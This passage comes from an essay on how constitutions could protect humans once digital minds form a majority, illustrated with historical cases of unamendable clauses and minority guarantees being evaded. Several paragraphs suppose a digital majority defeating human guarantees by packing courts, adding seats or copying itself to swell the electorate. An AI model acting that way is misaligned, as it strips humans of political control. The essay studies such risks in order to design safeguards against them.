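If digital citizens belong to the people and outnumber humans, they hold most of the constituent power. Eight billion humans would make up about 0.8% of a people that also included a trillion digital minds. This would be true even if only humans had made the original constitution, because constituent power belongs to the people as it is now, not to its founders. Sieyès defined a nation as a body of associates who live under a common law and share one legislature, and digital citizens would clearly meet that definition. He also argued that the nobles' privileges had made them a separate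 people within the nation, which might also apply to humans with a reserved chamber.

If digital minds do not belong to the people, humans keep the constituent power however small a minority they become. But then one people has made the constitution and imposed it on another, and digital minds can object that they never consented to it. Hardly any German alive today consented to the Basic Law either, but young Germans belong to the people whose constitution it is and can join with others to replace it. Digital minds could never replace the constitution they live under, even if they all agreed. The usual theory of constituent power could not explain why that constitution had authority over them, though whether it could ever be just to bind them on those terms is a separate question.

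German law currently suggests that digital citizens would be among the people who may replace the Basic Law. The 1990 rulings on foreign voters equate the people with German nationals, and an ordinary statute can decide who becomes a national. It would be strange if digital citizens could help elect the Bundestag but not help replace the Basic Law.

A state could require every digital mind to accept the human guarantees as a condition of citizenship. This would partly answer the complaint about consent, though the consent would mean little if engineers had built the mind to give it. Digital citizens could still vote for a new constitution, just as immigrants who swear loyalty to the existing one may.

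The founding text could also recognise humans and digital minds as two constituent peoples, and require both to approve any later constitution. There is a precedent in the United States. James Madison wrote in *Federalist* No. 39 that Americans would ratify their constitution as the peoples of separate states, not as a single nation. A state that did not ratify was not bound, and Rhode Island stayed out until 1790. Humans could permanently hold the same right to refuse any new constitution, however many digital minds wanted it.

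Requiring humans and digital citizens to agree separately is probably the best answer available within a single state, but it depends on digital citizens continuing to see themselves as one of two peoples. The French commoners also lived under a system that required separate orders to agree. In June 1789 their deputies declared themselves the National Assembly, arguing that they represented nearly everyone. If a digital majority did the same, humans could cite the founding text, but the majority could reply that a nation's constitution does not bind the nation.

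### Two peoples and a treaty

The remaining possibility is for humans and digital minds to have separate constitutions instead of forming a single people, an option Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise. They have in mind something like Rawls's "law of peoples", his principles of justice between societies. Digital minds would then have full constituent power over their own constitution and none over the human one. A treaty could settle property, energy and the treatment of each other's citizens, and neither side could lawfully rewrite it alone.

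If humans and digital minds had separate states bound by a treaty, neither group would live under a constitution that the other controlled. The main disadvantage is that humans' protection would then depend on the treaty. The digital state could withdraw from the treaty or break it, and humans would have no vote there to oppose this.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise a related worry about cooperation. Rawls thought that people have reason to agree on fair terms when they are roughly equal in power, vulnerable to one another, and dependent on the same moderately scarce resources. Artificial persons might be far more powerful than humans and need much less from them. They would be capable of fair cooperation, but they might not need it. The same worry applies within a single state, although the two groups would be harder to separate there because they would share courts, taxes and a legislature.

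The two peoples would also live in the same places. Ordinary treaties divide territory, but a data centre and the town next to it use the same water and electricity. If a digital contractor cheated a human customer, someone would have to decide whose courts heard the case. Joint courts could hear it, but the more matters the two peoples decided jointly, the more they would need rules for sharing power, and they would again have to settle how much say the larger population should have.

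Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also ask whether humans could opt in to the artificial persons' constitution, and whether artificial persons could opt in to the human one. Letting humans leave seems fair, especially for those who become emulations, though it would gradually reduce the number of people under the human constitution. Letting digital minds join the human constitution freely would be much riskier, because a few billion of them could then form a majority under it and replace it. Humans would have to control who joins, and the rule giving them that control would need as much protection as the guarantees themselves.

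## How determined majorities have defeated unamendable clauses

A majority can escape an unamendable clause without replacing the whole constitution. *From an unconstitutional constitutional amendment to an unconstitutional constitution* (Landau, Dixon and Roznai, 2019) cites research on presidents who try to outstay their term limits. They most often amend the constitution, and next most often replace it. Where the limit is unamendable, openly amending it is unlawful, so governments have used friendly courts, installed new judges, or stopped courts from reviewing amendments. Some have disobeyed the text. Much of the recent evidence comes from Latin America, where several countries made their term limits unamendable.

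### A court that set the clause aside

Article 239 of Honduras's 1982 constitution limited presidents to one term, and Article 374 prohibited amending that limit. Any official who proposed changing it immediately lost office and could not hold another for ten years. In 2009 the army removed President Manuel Zelaya, who had been planning a vote on whether to call a constituent assembly. Congress then deposed him. ConstitutionNet's *Honduras* recounts that Congress's supporters argued he had broken Article 239 by advocating changes to the term limit.

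Six years later, the political forces that had ousted Zelaya wanted re-election for themselves. According to *Report on Term-Limits Part I*, fifteen members of Congress, almost all from the governing National Party, challenged the ban in court, as did a former president, Rafael Callejas. On 22 April 2015 the Constitutional Chamber of the Supreme Court ruled in their favour. Landau and Sheppard (2015), in *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber’s Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits*, explain that the court argued mostly that the punishments for advocating re-election restricted free expression. That argument might have justified striking out the punishments, but the judges disapplied the whole of Article 239, including the term limit. They then disapplied Article 374 because the article it protected no longer had any effect.

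The judges thus reversed the order of a two-step repeal, which removes the protecting clause first. A clause that expressly barred its own amendment would not have helped, because nobody amended the constitution.

Landau and Sheppard point out that courts usually justify annulling amendments by saying they are defending what the people originally decided, but this term limit was part of the original constitution. They also report that Congress had illegally replaced four of the chamber's five judges in late 2012. One judge allegedly tried to withdraw his vote the day after the ruling. A single dissent would have sent the case to the full Supreme Court, but his colleagues did not let him change it. President Juan Orlando Hernández ran again in 2017 and won a disputed election.

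A court with a digital majority could copy this reasoning by holding that a human veto violated the constitution's guarantee of equality, disapplying the veto, and then finding that the eternity clause had lost its purpose. Drafters could reduce the risk by stating which provision prevails in a conflict, though judges willing to disapply the veto could also disapply that priority rule.

### Replacing the judges and then the text

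El Salvador's 1983 constitution had even more safeguards. Olmedo (2025), in *From Term Limits to No Limits*, counts six provisions against re-election. One took citizenship rights from anyone who promoted re-election, another declared that violating the alternation of presidents "compels insurrection", and Article 248 prohibited amending the rules on alternation. The Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber confirmed the ban on immediate re-election in 2014 and 2020.

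President Nayib Bukele's party won two-thirds of the seats in El Salvador's Legislative Assembly in February 2021. On 1 May, its first day, the new assembly dismissed every judge in the Constitutional Chamber and appointed replacements without following the constitution's selection procedure. In September the new judges ruled that Bukele could seek a second consecutive term because the ban on consecutive terms applied to the previous president, not the sitting one. He won in 2024. South Africa's government had also changed its highest court to defeat an entrenched voting right, enlarging both the court and the Senate in the 1950s.

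The ruling still barred a third consecutive term, so the assembly set out to amend the constitution. An amendment needed the approval of two successive legislatures, and voters would normally elect the second after the first had voted. On 29 April 2024 the outgoing legislature voted to let a single legislature both approve and ratify an amendment. Voters had already elected its successor in February, and that legislature ratified the change in January 2025. On 31 July 2025 the assembly approved and ratified indefinite re-election by 57 votes to 3, in three hours and 47 minutes.

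The ruling party had kept the eternity clause in Article 248 when it amended the constitution in 2024, so its July vote violated that clause. The majority did not need a two-step repeal because no independent court remained to hear the objection.

The July package also lengthened presidential terms from five years to six and abolished run-off elections. International IDEA's *Legislative Assembly approves indefinite presidential re-election* (2025) notes that the package cut Bukele's current term from five years to three so that he could run under the new rules in 2027. Prensa Libre's *Elecciones en El Salvador 2027* (2026) gives the election date as 28 February. The electoral tribunal has registered his candidacy and certified that it meets the constitution's requirements, according to Europa Press' *El TSE de El Salvador oficializa la inscripción de la candidatura* (2026). In August, Colón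 and Ramazzini's *Bukele Seeks Third Term in February Facing No Opposition* (2026) counted two opposition candidates, whose parties together could expect less than 3% of the vote.

Bukele seems to have a majority behind him. In polling that Olmedo cites, 67.3% of Salvadorans had some or a lot of confidence in the president. But 57.9% thought that criticising him or the government could get them into trouble, which makes the size of his support hard to judge.

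The guarantee could last only as long as the judges who enforced it stayed independent. Drafters who want to protect humans would therefore have to entrench the rules for appointing and dismissing judges as firmly as the guarantee. Even that may not be enough, since El Salvador's constitution prescribed a procedure for selecting judges and the assembly ignored it. International courts can object, but they act slowly. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held in 2023 that removing judges as Honduras did in 2012 violated due process, eight years after the replacement judges had abolished the term limit.

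### Taking amendments away from the court

A legislature can also leave the judges in office and take the relevant cases away from them. Slovakia and Pakistan both did this to courts that had inferred limits on the amending power.

In January 2019 Slovakia's Constitutional Court annulled part of a 2014 amendment that had introduced background checks on judges. *A Part of the Constitution Is Unconstitutional* explains that the court held the separation of powers and judicial independence to be part of a "material core" that parliament could not amend. According to Ľalík (2020), in *Slovakia on its way to Illiberal Democracy*, the ruling left the final decision to the people, since parliament could put an annulled amendment to a referendum.

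On 9 December 2020 Parliament passed a constitutional amendment that barred the court from reviewing such amendments. Of the 150 members, 91 voted for it, one more than necessary. The government had added the ban after the stage for outside comment and used a fast-track procedure intended for the pandemic.

Opposition members asked the court to annul the ban. India's Supreme Court had annulled a similar one in 1980, but the Slovak judges rejected the petition in May 2022 because the ban prevented them from reviewing the amendment that introduced it. According to *Unamendability Preserved in Slovakia, but only as a Last Resort* (2022), they said they would still have to intervene if an amendment threatened Slovakia's character as a democratic state under the rule of law. Nobody knows whether they would, or whether parliament would obey. In September 2025 parliament amended the constitution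 again, to recognise only two genders. DW reported that the amendment received exactly the 90 votes it needed.

Pakistan's constitution has barred courts from questioning constitutional amendments since 1985. Most of the Supreme Court's judges nevertheless held in 2015 that they could strike down an amendment that destroyed the constitution's main features, although they upheld the amendments being challenged. In November 2025 parliament passed the 27th Amendment, which moved constitutional cases, including any challenge to the amendment itself, from the Supreme Court to a new Federal Constitutional Court. The National Assembly approved it by 234 votes to 4, and the president appointed the new court's first judges on the prime minister's advice. Two senior Supreme Court judges resigned in protest.

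This method is harder to guard against than dismissing judges, because court reform is often legitimate. Germany, Italy and many other democracies have a separate constitutional court. A clause that froze the whole judicial system would prevent useful changes as well as hostile ones. A digital majority could have good reasons for creating a new court, such as a huge increase in cases, and still choose first judges who were likely to weaken the human guarantees.

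Courts that have not yet claimed the power to review amendments are in an even weaker position. *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy* notes that some observers hoped Hungary's Constitutional Court would adopt the doctrine to block, or at least delay, Viktor Orbán's constitutional changes. The court did not, and his government then reduced its powers.

### Obeying the words and defeating the guarantee

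The Fifteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution, ratified in 1870, forbids the states to deny anyone the vote because of race. It is not unamendable, but repeal would have needed the approval of three-quarters of the states, and white southerners who opposed Black suffrage never had a realistic prospect of getting it. Instead, starting with Mississippi in 1890, southern states adopted poll taxes, literacy tests and similar rules that did not mention race, which local registrars applied mainly against Black citizens. The number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

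Jackson Giles, a Black resident of Montgomery, Alabama, sued on behalf of more than 5,000 others whom the county's registrars had kept off the rolls. In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that if the registration system was a fraud, as Giles claimed, the Court could not cure it by adding another name to the fraudulent list. He also thought a court order would be useless if most white people in the state intended to keep Black people from voting. He wrote that relief from a political wrong on that scale had to come from the people of the state or the political branches of the national government.

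Effective relief took another 62 years, until Congress used its power under the Fifteenth Amendment to pass the Voting Rights Act in 1965. The neglected amendment was worth keeping because nobody had to win a new supermajority to restore it. But Black southerners had help from a national majority outside the South. If digital voters outnumbered humans everywhere, humans would have no larger human electorate to appeal to, though they might find allies among the digital voters.

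A guarantee of income can lose its value even without this kind of evasion. In *Constitutional Resilience and Unamendability*, Contiades and Fotiadou (2019) discuss Greece and Portugal, whose constitutions featured social rights prominently during the financial crisis. They argue that these rights increased the crisis's damage to the constitution instead of protecting the people who held them. Abolishing the rights would have been highly symbolic but perhaps would have changed little in practice. Human subsistence rights could lose their value in the same way if the treasury could not, or said it could not, pay for them.

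### A clause that its authors added later

In Bangladesh, a court removed the unamendable clause itself. The Awami League held well over two-thirds of the seats in parliament, and in June 2011 it passed a large package of constitutional amendments by 291 votes to 1 while the main opposition party boycotted the session. The package abolished the neutral caretaker governments that had supervised elections and inserted Article 7B, which made the preamble, the fundamental rights and many other provisions unamendable.

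A student-led uprising forced Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina out of office in August 2024. That December the High Court struck down Article 7B, along with the abolition of caretaker governments and several other parts of the 2011 package. Litigants who wanted the rest annulled appealed to the country's highest court. In February 2026, while that appeal was pending, voters elected a new parliament and approved a programme of constitutional reform in a referendum on the same day.

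Article 7B had lasted thirteen years, but for nearly all of that time the party that wrote it was in power and had no wish to break it. The article was also added by amendment, so on Roznai's theory a later amendment could have repealed it. The main opposition's boycott further weakened the case for treating it as permanent. Humans who added their guarantees to an existing constitution would at least want broad support among the humans voting at the time.

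### How long constitutions last

These cases are all failures, so they cannot show how often guarantees fail. Data on whole constitutions give a rough base rate. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, found that national constitutions since 1789 have lasted about 19 years on average.

If every constitution faced the same risk of ending each year, whatever its age, and the mean life were 19 years, the share still in force after *t* years would be *e*<sup>−*t*/19</sup>. About 59% would survive ten years, 7% fifty years, and 0.5% a century.

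Constant risk is a simplification that is too pessimistic over long periods. In an article summarising their research, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton estimated that 19% of constitutions reach the age of fifty, nearly three times what the formula predicts. The United States Constitution has been in force since 1789. Under constant risk, a constitution would have about a one in 260,000 chance of lasting that long, yet there have been only about a thousand national constitutions. This is probably because fragile constitutions fail early, leaving a sturdier group with a lower yearly risk. Failures also cluster around wars, coups and the collapse of empires, so the risk in any one country varies considerably over time.

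A guarantee can also outlive the constitution that contains it. El Salvador replaced its constitution many times, but Olmedo writes that every version since 1841 had banned consecutive presidential terms. The ban was not always effective, since the dictator Maximiliano Hernández Martínez obtained exceptions for himself in 1939 and 1944. A guarantee can also fail while the constitution survives, as it did for Black voters in the American South. The 19-year average is therefore a poor estimate of how long any particular right will last, but it shows how unusual a constitution would have to be to protect humans for centuries.

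Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that longer-lasting constitutions tend to be easier to amend, more detailed, and more inclusive, meaning that more groups took part in making them and have a stake in keeping them. These are statistical associations, and stable countries may find it easier to write inclusive constitutions. Still, two of the three suggest that a constitution entrenched by humans would be less likely to last. Unamendable clauses reduce flexibility, and a constitution that humans wrote before digital minds could vote would exclude the group that later became the majority.

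Drafters could recover some flexibility by protecting only a few guarantees and making everything else easy to change. Contiades and Fotiadou think unamendability can make a constitution more resilient only if it somehow encourages adaptation in the rest of the text. They warn that "what does not bend often breaks". Inclusion is harder to recover, though early digital minds could take part in drafting before they gained the right to vote.

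### Upheavals at digital speed

Using the historical average also assumes that politics moves at a human pace. Bostrom and Shulman warn that upheavals might happen on a digital timescale, in which case constitutions would fail much sooner in calendar time. The table below applies the constant-risk formula to faster politics.

| Speed of political change | Mean life of a constitution | Chance of lasting 10 years | Chance of lasting 80 years |
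|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 19 years | 59% | 1.5% |
| Twice as fast | 9.5 years | 35% | 0.02% |
| Ten times as fast | 1.9 years | 0.5% | Practically zero |

Digital minds could shorten the lives of constitutions, but probably not in proportion to how fast they think. At a thousand times the historical speed, the average constitution would last a week. But constitutions end partly because leaders die, harvests fail and armies cross borders, and none of these speeds up just because some citizens think faster. A society of digital minds would still need months or years to build power stations and chip factories. If humans kept a part in elections and courts, some political events could move no faster than humans do. Propaganda, party splits and legislative bargaining could still accelerate a great deal, and even doubling the rate at which constitutions end would make an ordinary one very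 unlikely to outlast a human life.

Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security requires "ultra-stable peace and socioeconomic protections". Nothing in constitutional history suggests that wording alone could provide them. Whether a digital majority might have other reasons to respect them is a separate question.

El Salvador's assembly approved and ratified its amendment in less than four hours, too little time for any opposition to organise. Digital legislators who thought a thousand times faster than humans would experience four hours as more than five months and could fairly say that they had debated the matter at length, but human voters would still have only four hours to respond. A constitution that aimed to protect human voters should therefore set waiting periods in calendar time. It should also require an election after the first vote, since El Salvador's legislature avoided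 that check by voting when the election was already over.

### Where clauses held or delayed a majority

Some clauses have worked, at least for a time. In May 2009 Niger's Constitutional Court relied on an unamendable term limit to reject a proposed referendum. Landau and colleagues note that the proposal would have suspended the constitution and let President Mamadou Tandja stay for three more years. Tandja dissolved parliament, dismissed the judges and held a referendum in August anyway. Officials announced an overwhelming victory for him. The clause delayed Tandja by about ten weeks and made it plain that he was acting unlawfully, but he stayed in power until soldiers overthrew him six months after the vote.

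The Czech clause was more effective. A single member of parliament, Miloš Melčák, brought the case that stopped the early elections planned for 2009, and the ruling is named after him (Preuss). Politicians obeyed the ruling, and the elections took place at the end of the normal term in May 2010.

The United States Constitution originally had an unamendable clause with an expiry date. Article V prohibited any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves, a concession to the states of the Deep South. By 1798 every state had banned the trade under its own laws, though South Carolina reopened it in 1803. The clause protected an abhorrent trade, but nobody amended it and it lasted its full term. Congress passed a national ban in 1807, which took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed.

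The Czech parties and the American opponents of the slave trade may have complied because they could get what they wanted lawfully by waiting, about seven months for the Czechs and less than twenty years for the Americans. A digital majority facing a permanent guarantee for humans would have no end date to wait for.

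## Guaranteed shares of power for outnumbered groups

Guaranteeing humans a share of power would be new, but reserved seats, group vetoes and protected electoral rolls have a long history. South Africa, Cyprus, Zimbabwe, Bosnia and New Caledonia all adopted one of these for a group too small to expect to hold power by numbers alone. South Africa is the clearest example of how a parliament can meet a supermajority requirement without winning over any opponents.

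### The Cape franchise

When four British colonies formed the Union of South Africa in 1910, only the Cape had many voters who were not white. Any man there could vote if he passed property and literacy tests. About 85% of those who qualified were white, and the rest were African or Coloured, the South African term for people of mostly mixed descent. The northern colonies let only white men vote, and Cape politicians wanted to protect their system from a parliament that northerners could dominate.

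Under section 35 of the Imperial Parliament's *South Africa Act, 1909*, a law could disqualify Cape voters because of race only if both houses sat together and two-thirds of all their members approved it. Section 152 required the same majority to change section 35 or section 152 itself, so an ordinary majority could not first remove the protection and then disqualify the voters. The section also protected the equality of English and Dutch as official languages. The Act allowed only people of European descent to sit in parliament, which excluded Coloured and African people.

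In *The Myth of "Cape Liberalism"* (1956), a hostile account in a left-wing magazine, Ausi recalls that the Cape's liberals thought nobody could assemble a two-thirds majority against these voters. W. P. Schreiner, a former Cape prime minister, called the clause a trap and warned that a few disloyal Cape members would be enough to defeat it. He was right about African voters, whom a joint sitting removed from the common roll in April 1936 by 169 votes to 11 (Umsebenzi, *Hertzog's Native Bill Passed*, 1936) and gave three white representatives instead.

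By then Parliament had also weakened the Coloured vote without amending section 35, which stopped it from disqualifying Coloured voters but did not limit how many white voters it could add. In 1930 it enfranchised white women but not Coloured women, which roughly halved the value of the Coloured vote. In 1931 it exempted white men, but not Coloured men, from the property and literacy tests. By 1953, on Ausi's figures, only 47,849 of the Cape's 602,912 voters were Coloured, or about 8%.

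### The Harris judgments

The National Party won the 1948 election on a programme of apartheid. Coloured voters could still tip several Cape seats against it, so in 1951 the government passed a law moving them to a separate roll, where they would elect four members of their own. The government lacked a two-thirds majority and passed the law by a simple majority in each house. Ministers argued that the Statute of Westminster, a British law of 1931, had made South Africa's Parliament sovereign, so old procedural rules could not bind it.

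Four Coloured voters sued, and the case was named after one of them, Harris. On 20 March 1952 the Appellate Division, the country's highest court, unanimously annulled the law. The five judges agreed that Parliament was sovereign but held that, for this kind of law, "Parliament" meant the two houses sitting together and reaching a two-thirds majority. According to liberalism.co.za's *Constitutional Crisis (1951-1955)*, Prime Minister D. F. Malan announced the same day that neither Parliament nor the people would accept the ruling.

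His government then created a "High Court of Parliament", in which members of parliament could overrule the judges by majority vote. The opposition boycotted it, and in August the remaining members reversed the Harris ruling. In a second Harris judgment that November, the Appellate Division also annulled the law creating the new court. It held that this court was only Parliament under another name, and that a guarantee of this kind implied a right to have a real court enforce it.

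Malan gave way, and Coloured voters voted on the common roll in the 1953 election. He then tried to win over opposition members, but at a joint sitting in September 1953 he fell 16 votes short of two-thirds, according to the press report *Cape Voting Bill*. Another attempt failed in 1954. By then the entrenchment had worked for six years against a hostile government.

### How to make a two-thirds majority

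Malan's successor, J. G. Strijdom, found a gap in the 1909 Act's protections. Section 25 let Parliament change the Senate's composition by ordinary law after ten years, and section 152 did not protect the Senate.

If a government holds *G* of the *N* seats in a joint sitting, it can reach two-thirds by adding *x* loyal members, where

(*G* + *x*)/(*N* + *x*) ≥ 2/3, so *x* ≥ 2*N* − 3*G*.

Strijdom had 94 supporters in the lower house and 30 in the Senate, for a total of 124 out of 207, but he needed 138. By the formula, he needed 42 new members. His Senate Act of 1955 added 41 seats, from 48 to 89, but it also ended proportional representation, so the larger party in each province took all of its seats. Government senators rose from 30 to 77, while opposition senators fell from 18 to 12. The Press' *Upper House in Africa* (1955) put the government's total in a joint sitting at 171 votes, five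 more than it needed.

The government also enlarged the Appellate Division from five judges to eleven for constitutional cases. Early in 1956, a joint sitting that included the new senators revived the 1951 law and removed the entrenchment of the Cape franchise.

Two Coloured voters challenged both the Senate Act and the 1956 amendment. In November the enlarged court ruled against them by ten to one in *Collins v. Minister of the Interior*. Horrell's *A Survey of Race Relations in South Africa* reports the Chief Justice's reasoning that the Senate Act was lawful because it did not itself affect anyone's vote, that the amendment was lawful because it had the support of two-thirds of a joint sitting, and that Parliament's motive for combining them was irrelevant. The only dissenter, Oliver Schreiner, the son of W. P. Schreiner, held that a Senate created just to supply the missing votes was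 not a house of Parliament in the sense that section 152 required.

Schreiner's reading was better, since the majority's let the government choose the people whose agreement it needed. But the new judges probably did not change the outcome. Chief Justice Centlivres, who had insisted on the exact procedure in the first Harris judgment after the government ignored it, joined the majority in *Collins* and accepted the government's use of that procedure to defeat the guarantee.

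The separate roll did not last either. Coloured voters first elected their four white representatives in 1958, and a 1968 law abolished those seats from 1970. In 1960 the government made the Senate smaller again because it no longer needed most of the seats. Uys had complained in *The Senate Farce* in 1959 that the enlarged Senate had done nothing notable except create an all-white roll and help make Hendrik Verwoerd prime minister.

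The same two-thirds rule in section 152 also protected the language guarantee. After 1956 the government had the votes to abolish the guarantee but did not try, and the republican constitution of 1961 kept it. English speakers were a large part of the white electorate and dominated business, so attacking them would have hurt the National Party far more than attacking 48,000 Coloured voters did.

To protect humans, a supermajority rule must also fix the makeup of the body that votes. If a digital majority could create seats or redraw constituencies by ordinary law, it could repeat Strijdom's method. The 1930 franchise law is at least as worrying a precedent, because digital minds could enlarge the electorate in the same way by copying themselves, without any legislation.

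### Cyprus

Turkish Cypriots made up about 18% of the population when Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960. The constitution gave them 15 of the 50 seats in the House of Representatives, 30% of civil service posts and the vice-presidency. Greek Cypriots elected the president, and the president and vice-president could each veto decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security. Tax laws needed separate majorities of the Greek and Turkish members. Greece, Turkey and Britain had settled the main terms in 1959, and they guaranteed the result in a treaty.

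On paper, Turkish Cypriots had the strongest protection of any of these groups. The 1960 constitution of Cyprus barred amendment of 48 "basic articles", in whole or in part, including the ones that divided power. Amending any other article required the votes of two-thirds of the Greek members of the House of Representatives and two-thirds of the Turkish members. A constitutional court with a neutral foreign president decided disputes.

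The vetoes soon stopped the government from working. In 1961 Turkish members refused to renew the tax laws, partly because the president, Archbishop Makarios, had not divided civil service posts as promised. The two sides also disagreed over whether the main towns should have separate Greek and Turkish councils. Ernst Forsthoff, a German jurist who had studied under Carl Schmitt, resigned as the court's president in 1963 after Makarios indicated he would ignore a ruling on the councils.

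On 30 November 1963 Makarios proposed thirteen changes, among them an end to both leaders' vetoes and to separate majorities in the House. Several would have altered basic articles. The Turkish side refused, and serious fighting began three weeks later. Accounts differ on whether Turkish Cypriots left the government or Greek Cypriots drove them out. Many Turkish Cypriots withdrew into armed enclaves.

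Nobody ever amended the basic articles. In 1964 the Greek members passed laws without their Turkish colleagues, and a reorganised Supreme Court upheld this under a doctrine of necessity, on the ground that the state had to keep functioning. The 1960 constitution is still formally in force in the Republic of Cyprus and reserves the vice-presidency for a Turkish Cypriot, but the office is empty. An unamendable clause guaranteeing humans a share of power could likewise remain unchanged while an emergency doctrine allowed the state to function without them.

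The guarantors did not restore the arrangement. Turkey threatened to invade in 1964 but held back under American pressure. It invaded in July 1974, after Greece's military government organised a coup against Makarios. The treaty allowed a guarantor to act alone only to restore the state of affairs the treaty had created. Turkey instead kept about a third of the island, where Turkish Cypriots declared a separate state in 1983 that only Turkey recognises. Turkish Cypriots gained self-government and physical security, while the Greek Cypriots who had to flee the north suffered terribly. But Turkish Cypriots did not regain their share of power in the common state.

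### Zimbabwe

The Lancaster House agreement of 1979 ended a civil war and white minority rule in Rhodesia, which became Zimbabwe in 1980. It reserved 20 of the 100 seats in the House of Assembly and 10 of the 40 in the Senate for white people, who were about 3% of the population.

For the first seven years, the Assembly could change this only by a unanimous vote, so any one white member could block a change. This was in effect a group-consent rule with an end date, because after seven years the votes of 70 members would be enough.

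The guaranteed share of seats far exceeded the white share of votes. In the 1985 election about 34,000 people voted for the 20 white seats and about 2.9 million for the other 80, so a vote on the white roll counted about 21 times as much as any other. Fifteen of the white seats went to the party of Ian Smith, Rhodesia's last white prime minister. Robert Mugabe, then prime minister, saw this as proof that most white voters had not accepted the new order.

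The special protection lapsed in April 1987, and Parliament abolished the reserved seats later that year. The two main black nationalist parties had won 79 seats in 1985, more than the 70 votes needed. Mugabe had kept the bargain for its full term, perhaps because it constrained him little. His party had a majority without the white members, who could not block ordinary laws. He also wanted foreign aid and the continued work of white farmers and managers.

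White Zimbabweans lost their property much later than their seats. The constitution protected landowners against seizure without compensation for ten years, again with a unanimity rule. When that period ended in 1990, Parliament made it easier to take land. From 2000 the government and its supporters seized most white-owned commercial farms, and a constitutional amendment in 2005 stopped the owners from challenging the seizures in court. A minority whose guarantee expires needs other protection by then.

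### Bosnia

The constitution of Bosnia and Herzegovina is an annex to the Dayton peace agreement, which ended a war that killed about 100,000 people between 1992 and 1995. It recognises Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats as "constituent peoples". At the 2013 census, Bosniaks made up about half of the population, Serbs 31% and Croats 15%. Each people has one member of the three-person presidency and five of the fifteen seats in the House of Peoples, the upper chamber.

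In Bosnia, if most of one people's delegates declare that a bill would damage that people's vital interests, the bill needs a majority in each of the three peoples' delegations. Each people can also use this rule to block constitutional amendments. The constitution has an eternity clause that protects human rights and expressly protects itself, but it does not cover the division of power. Bosnia has amended its constitution only once, in 2009, to settle the status of the district of Brčko.

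These vetoes have lasted for 31 years with a lot of outside help. NATO troops enforced the peace at first, and a smaller European force later took over. In 1997 foreign governments allowed the High Representative, the international official who oversees the agreement, to impose laws and dismiss elected officials. An official with these powers can change the guarantees as well as enforce them. On election night in October 2022, High Representative Christian Schmidt enlarged the upper house of the Bosniak and Croat half of the country.

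Serbs also have a territory, Republika Srpska, with its own government and police on 49% of the land. Croats have no equivalent, and another group can more easily take control of their share of power. The presidency's Croat member must declare himself a Croat, but Bosniaks in the same half of the country can also vote for that seat, and they outnumber Croats there by about three to one. Željko Komšić won the seat four times, and the main Croat parties complain that Bosniak voters put him there. If a constitution reserved seats for human candidates but let everyone vote for them, a digital majority could choose which humans won.

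The arrangement excludes anyone who belongs to none of the three peoples. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not stand for the presidency or the House of Peoples. In *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that this was unlawful discrimination. The judges accepted that the rules had helped end a brutal war, but thought Bosnia could now share power without shutting other citizens out. Seventeen years later, Bosnia has not changed the rules, despite pressure from the European Union.

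Slaven Kovačević, a political scientist, brought a broader challenge, complaining that where he lived and how others identified themselves restricted which candidates he could vote for. A chamber of the same court agreed with him in August 2023, but its Grand Chamber declared his application inadmissible in June 2025. The 2009 judgment still stood, but it was not extended to voters. Kovačević then ran for the Croat seat on the presidency in 2026 and lost.

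### New Caledonia

New Caledonia is a French territory in the Pacific whose indigenous people, the Kanaks, still made up about half of the population in the 1950s. In 1972 the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, recommended large-scale immigration by French citizens to head off nationalist demands. Of these cases, this one comes closest to manufacturing voters. Kanaks now make up about 41% of the population, which makes them the largest group but not a majority.

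Years of violence in New Caledonia ended in June 1988 with an agreement between independence leaders, loyalists and the French government, according to Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Les accords de Matignon* (2026). A second accord, in 1998, restricted who could vote for the provincial assemblies, which also supply the members of the territory's Congress. In 2007 France added a strict version of this restriction to its constitution. In general, only people who had settled there by November 1998, and their children, could vote in provincial elections. The rule excluded 7.5% of the territory's French voters in 1999 and about 19% by 2023.

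New Caledonia's restrictions on newcomers' voting protect Kanaks by limiting the number of other voters, like the cap on digital voters discussed earlier. Kanaks have no reserved seats, and the rule applies to white and Polynesian newcomers alike. But Kanaks are also outnumbered in the French Parliament, which can change the rule by amending France's constitution with a three-fifths vote.

In May 2024 the National Assembly in Paris approved an amendment to let anyone with ten years' residence vote in New Caledonia's provincial elections. The riots that followed killed 14 people and caused more than €2 billion in damage. President Emmanuel Macron suspended the amendment in June, after calling an early parliamentary election, and his new government dropped it that autumn. The provincial elections due in 2024 had still not taken place in October 2025, when PINA's *Manoeuvring in Paris delays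 decision on New Caledonia elections* (2025) reported another delay.

On 20 May 2026, the French Parliament made a narrower change, opening the restricted roll to people born in New Caledonia through an organic law, which ranks below the constitution. The Constitutional Council upheld the law eight days later, according to Nouvelle-Calédonie La 1ère's *Élections provinciales 2026 en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026). The law added 10,519 voters, as Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Provinciales : ces natifs qui votent pour la première fois* (2026) reported on election day, 28 June. They made up about 5% of the final roll of 192,584 given in the same newspaper's *Provinciales : 192 584 électeurs inscrits sur la liste électorale spéciale* (2026).

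New Caledonia still has no lasting settlement. The main independence coalition rejected the Bougival accord of July 2025, which would have created a State of New Caledonia within France. In August 2026 the UPM, a smaller pro-independence party, declared the accord over, though it wants to keep parts of it (Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *L’UPM acte la fin de Bougival et se tourne vers 2027* (2026)).

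### What helped a guarantee last

| Group | Share of population | Guarantee | Rule protecting it | Time in effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured voters in the Cape | About 9% of South Africa | Vote on the common roll | Two-thirds of a joint sitting | 1910–1956 | The government enlarged the Senate to reach two-thirds |
| Turkish Cypriots | 18% | 30% of seats, vetoes | Unamendable articles, treaty with three guarantors | 1960–1963 | Deadlock, fighting, later partition |
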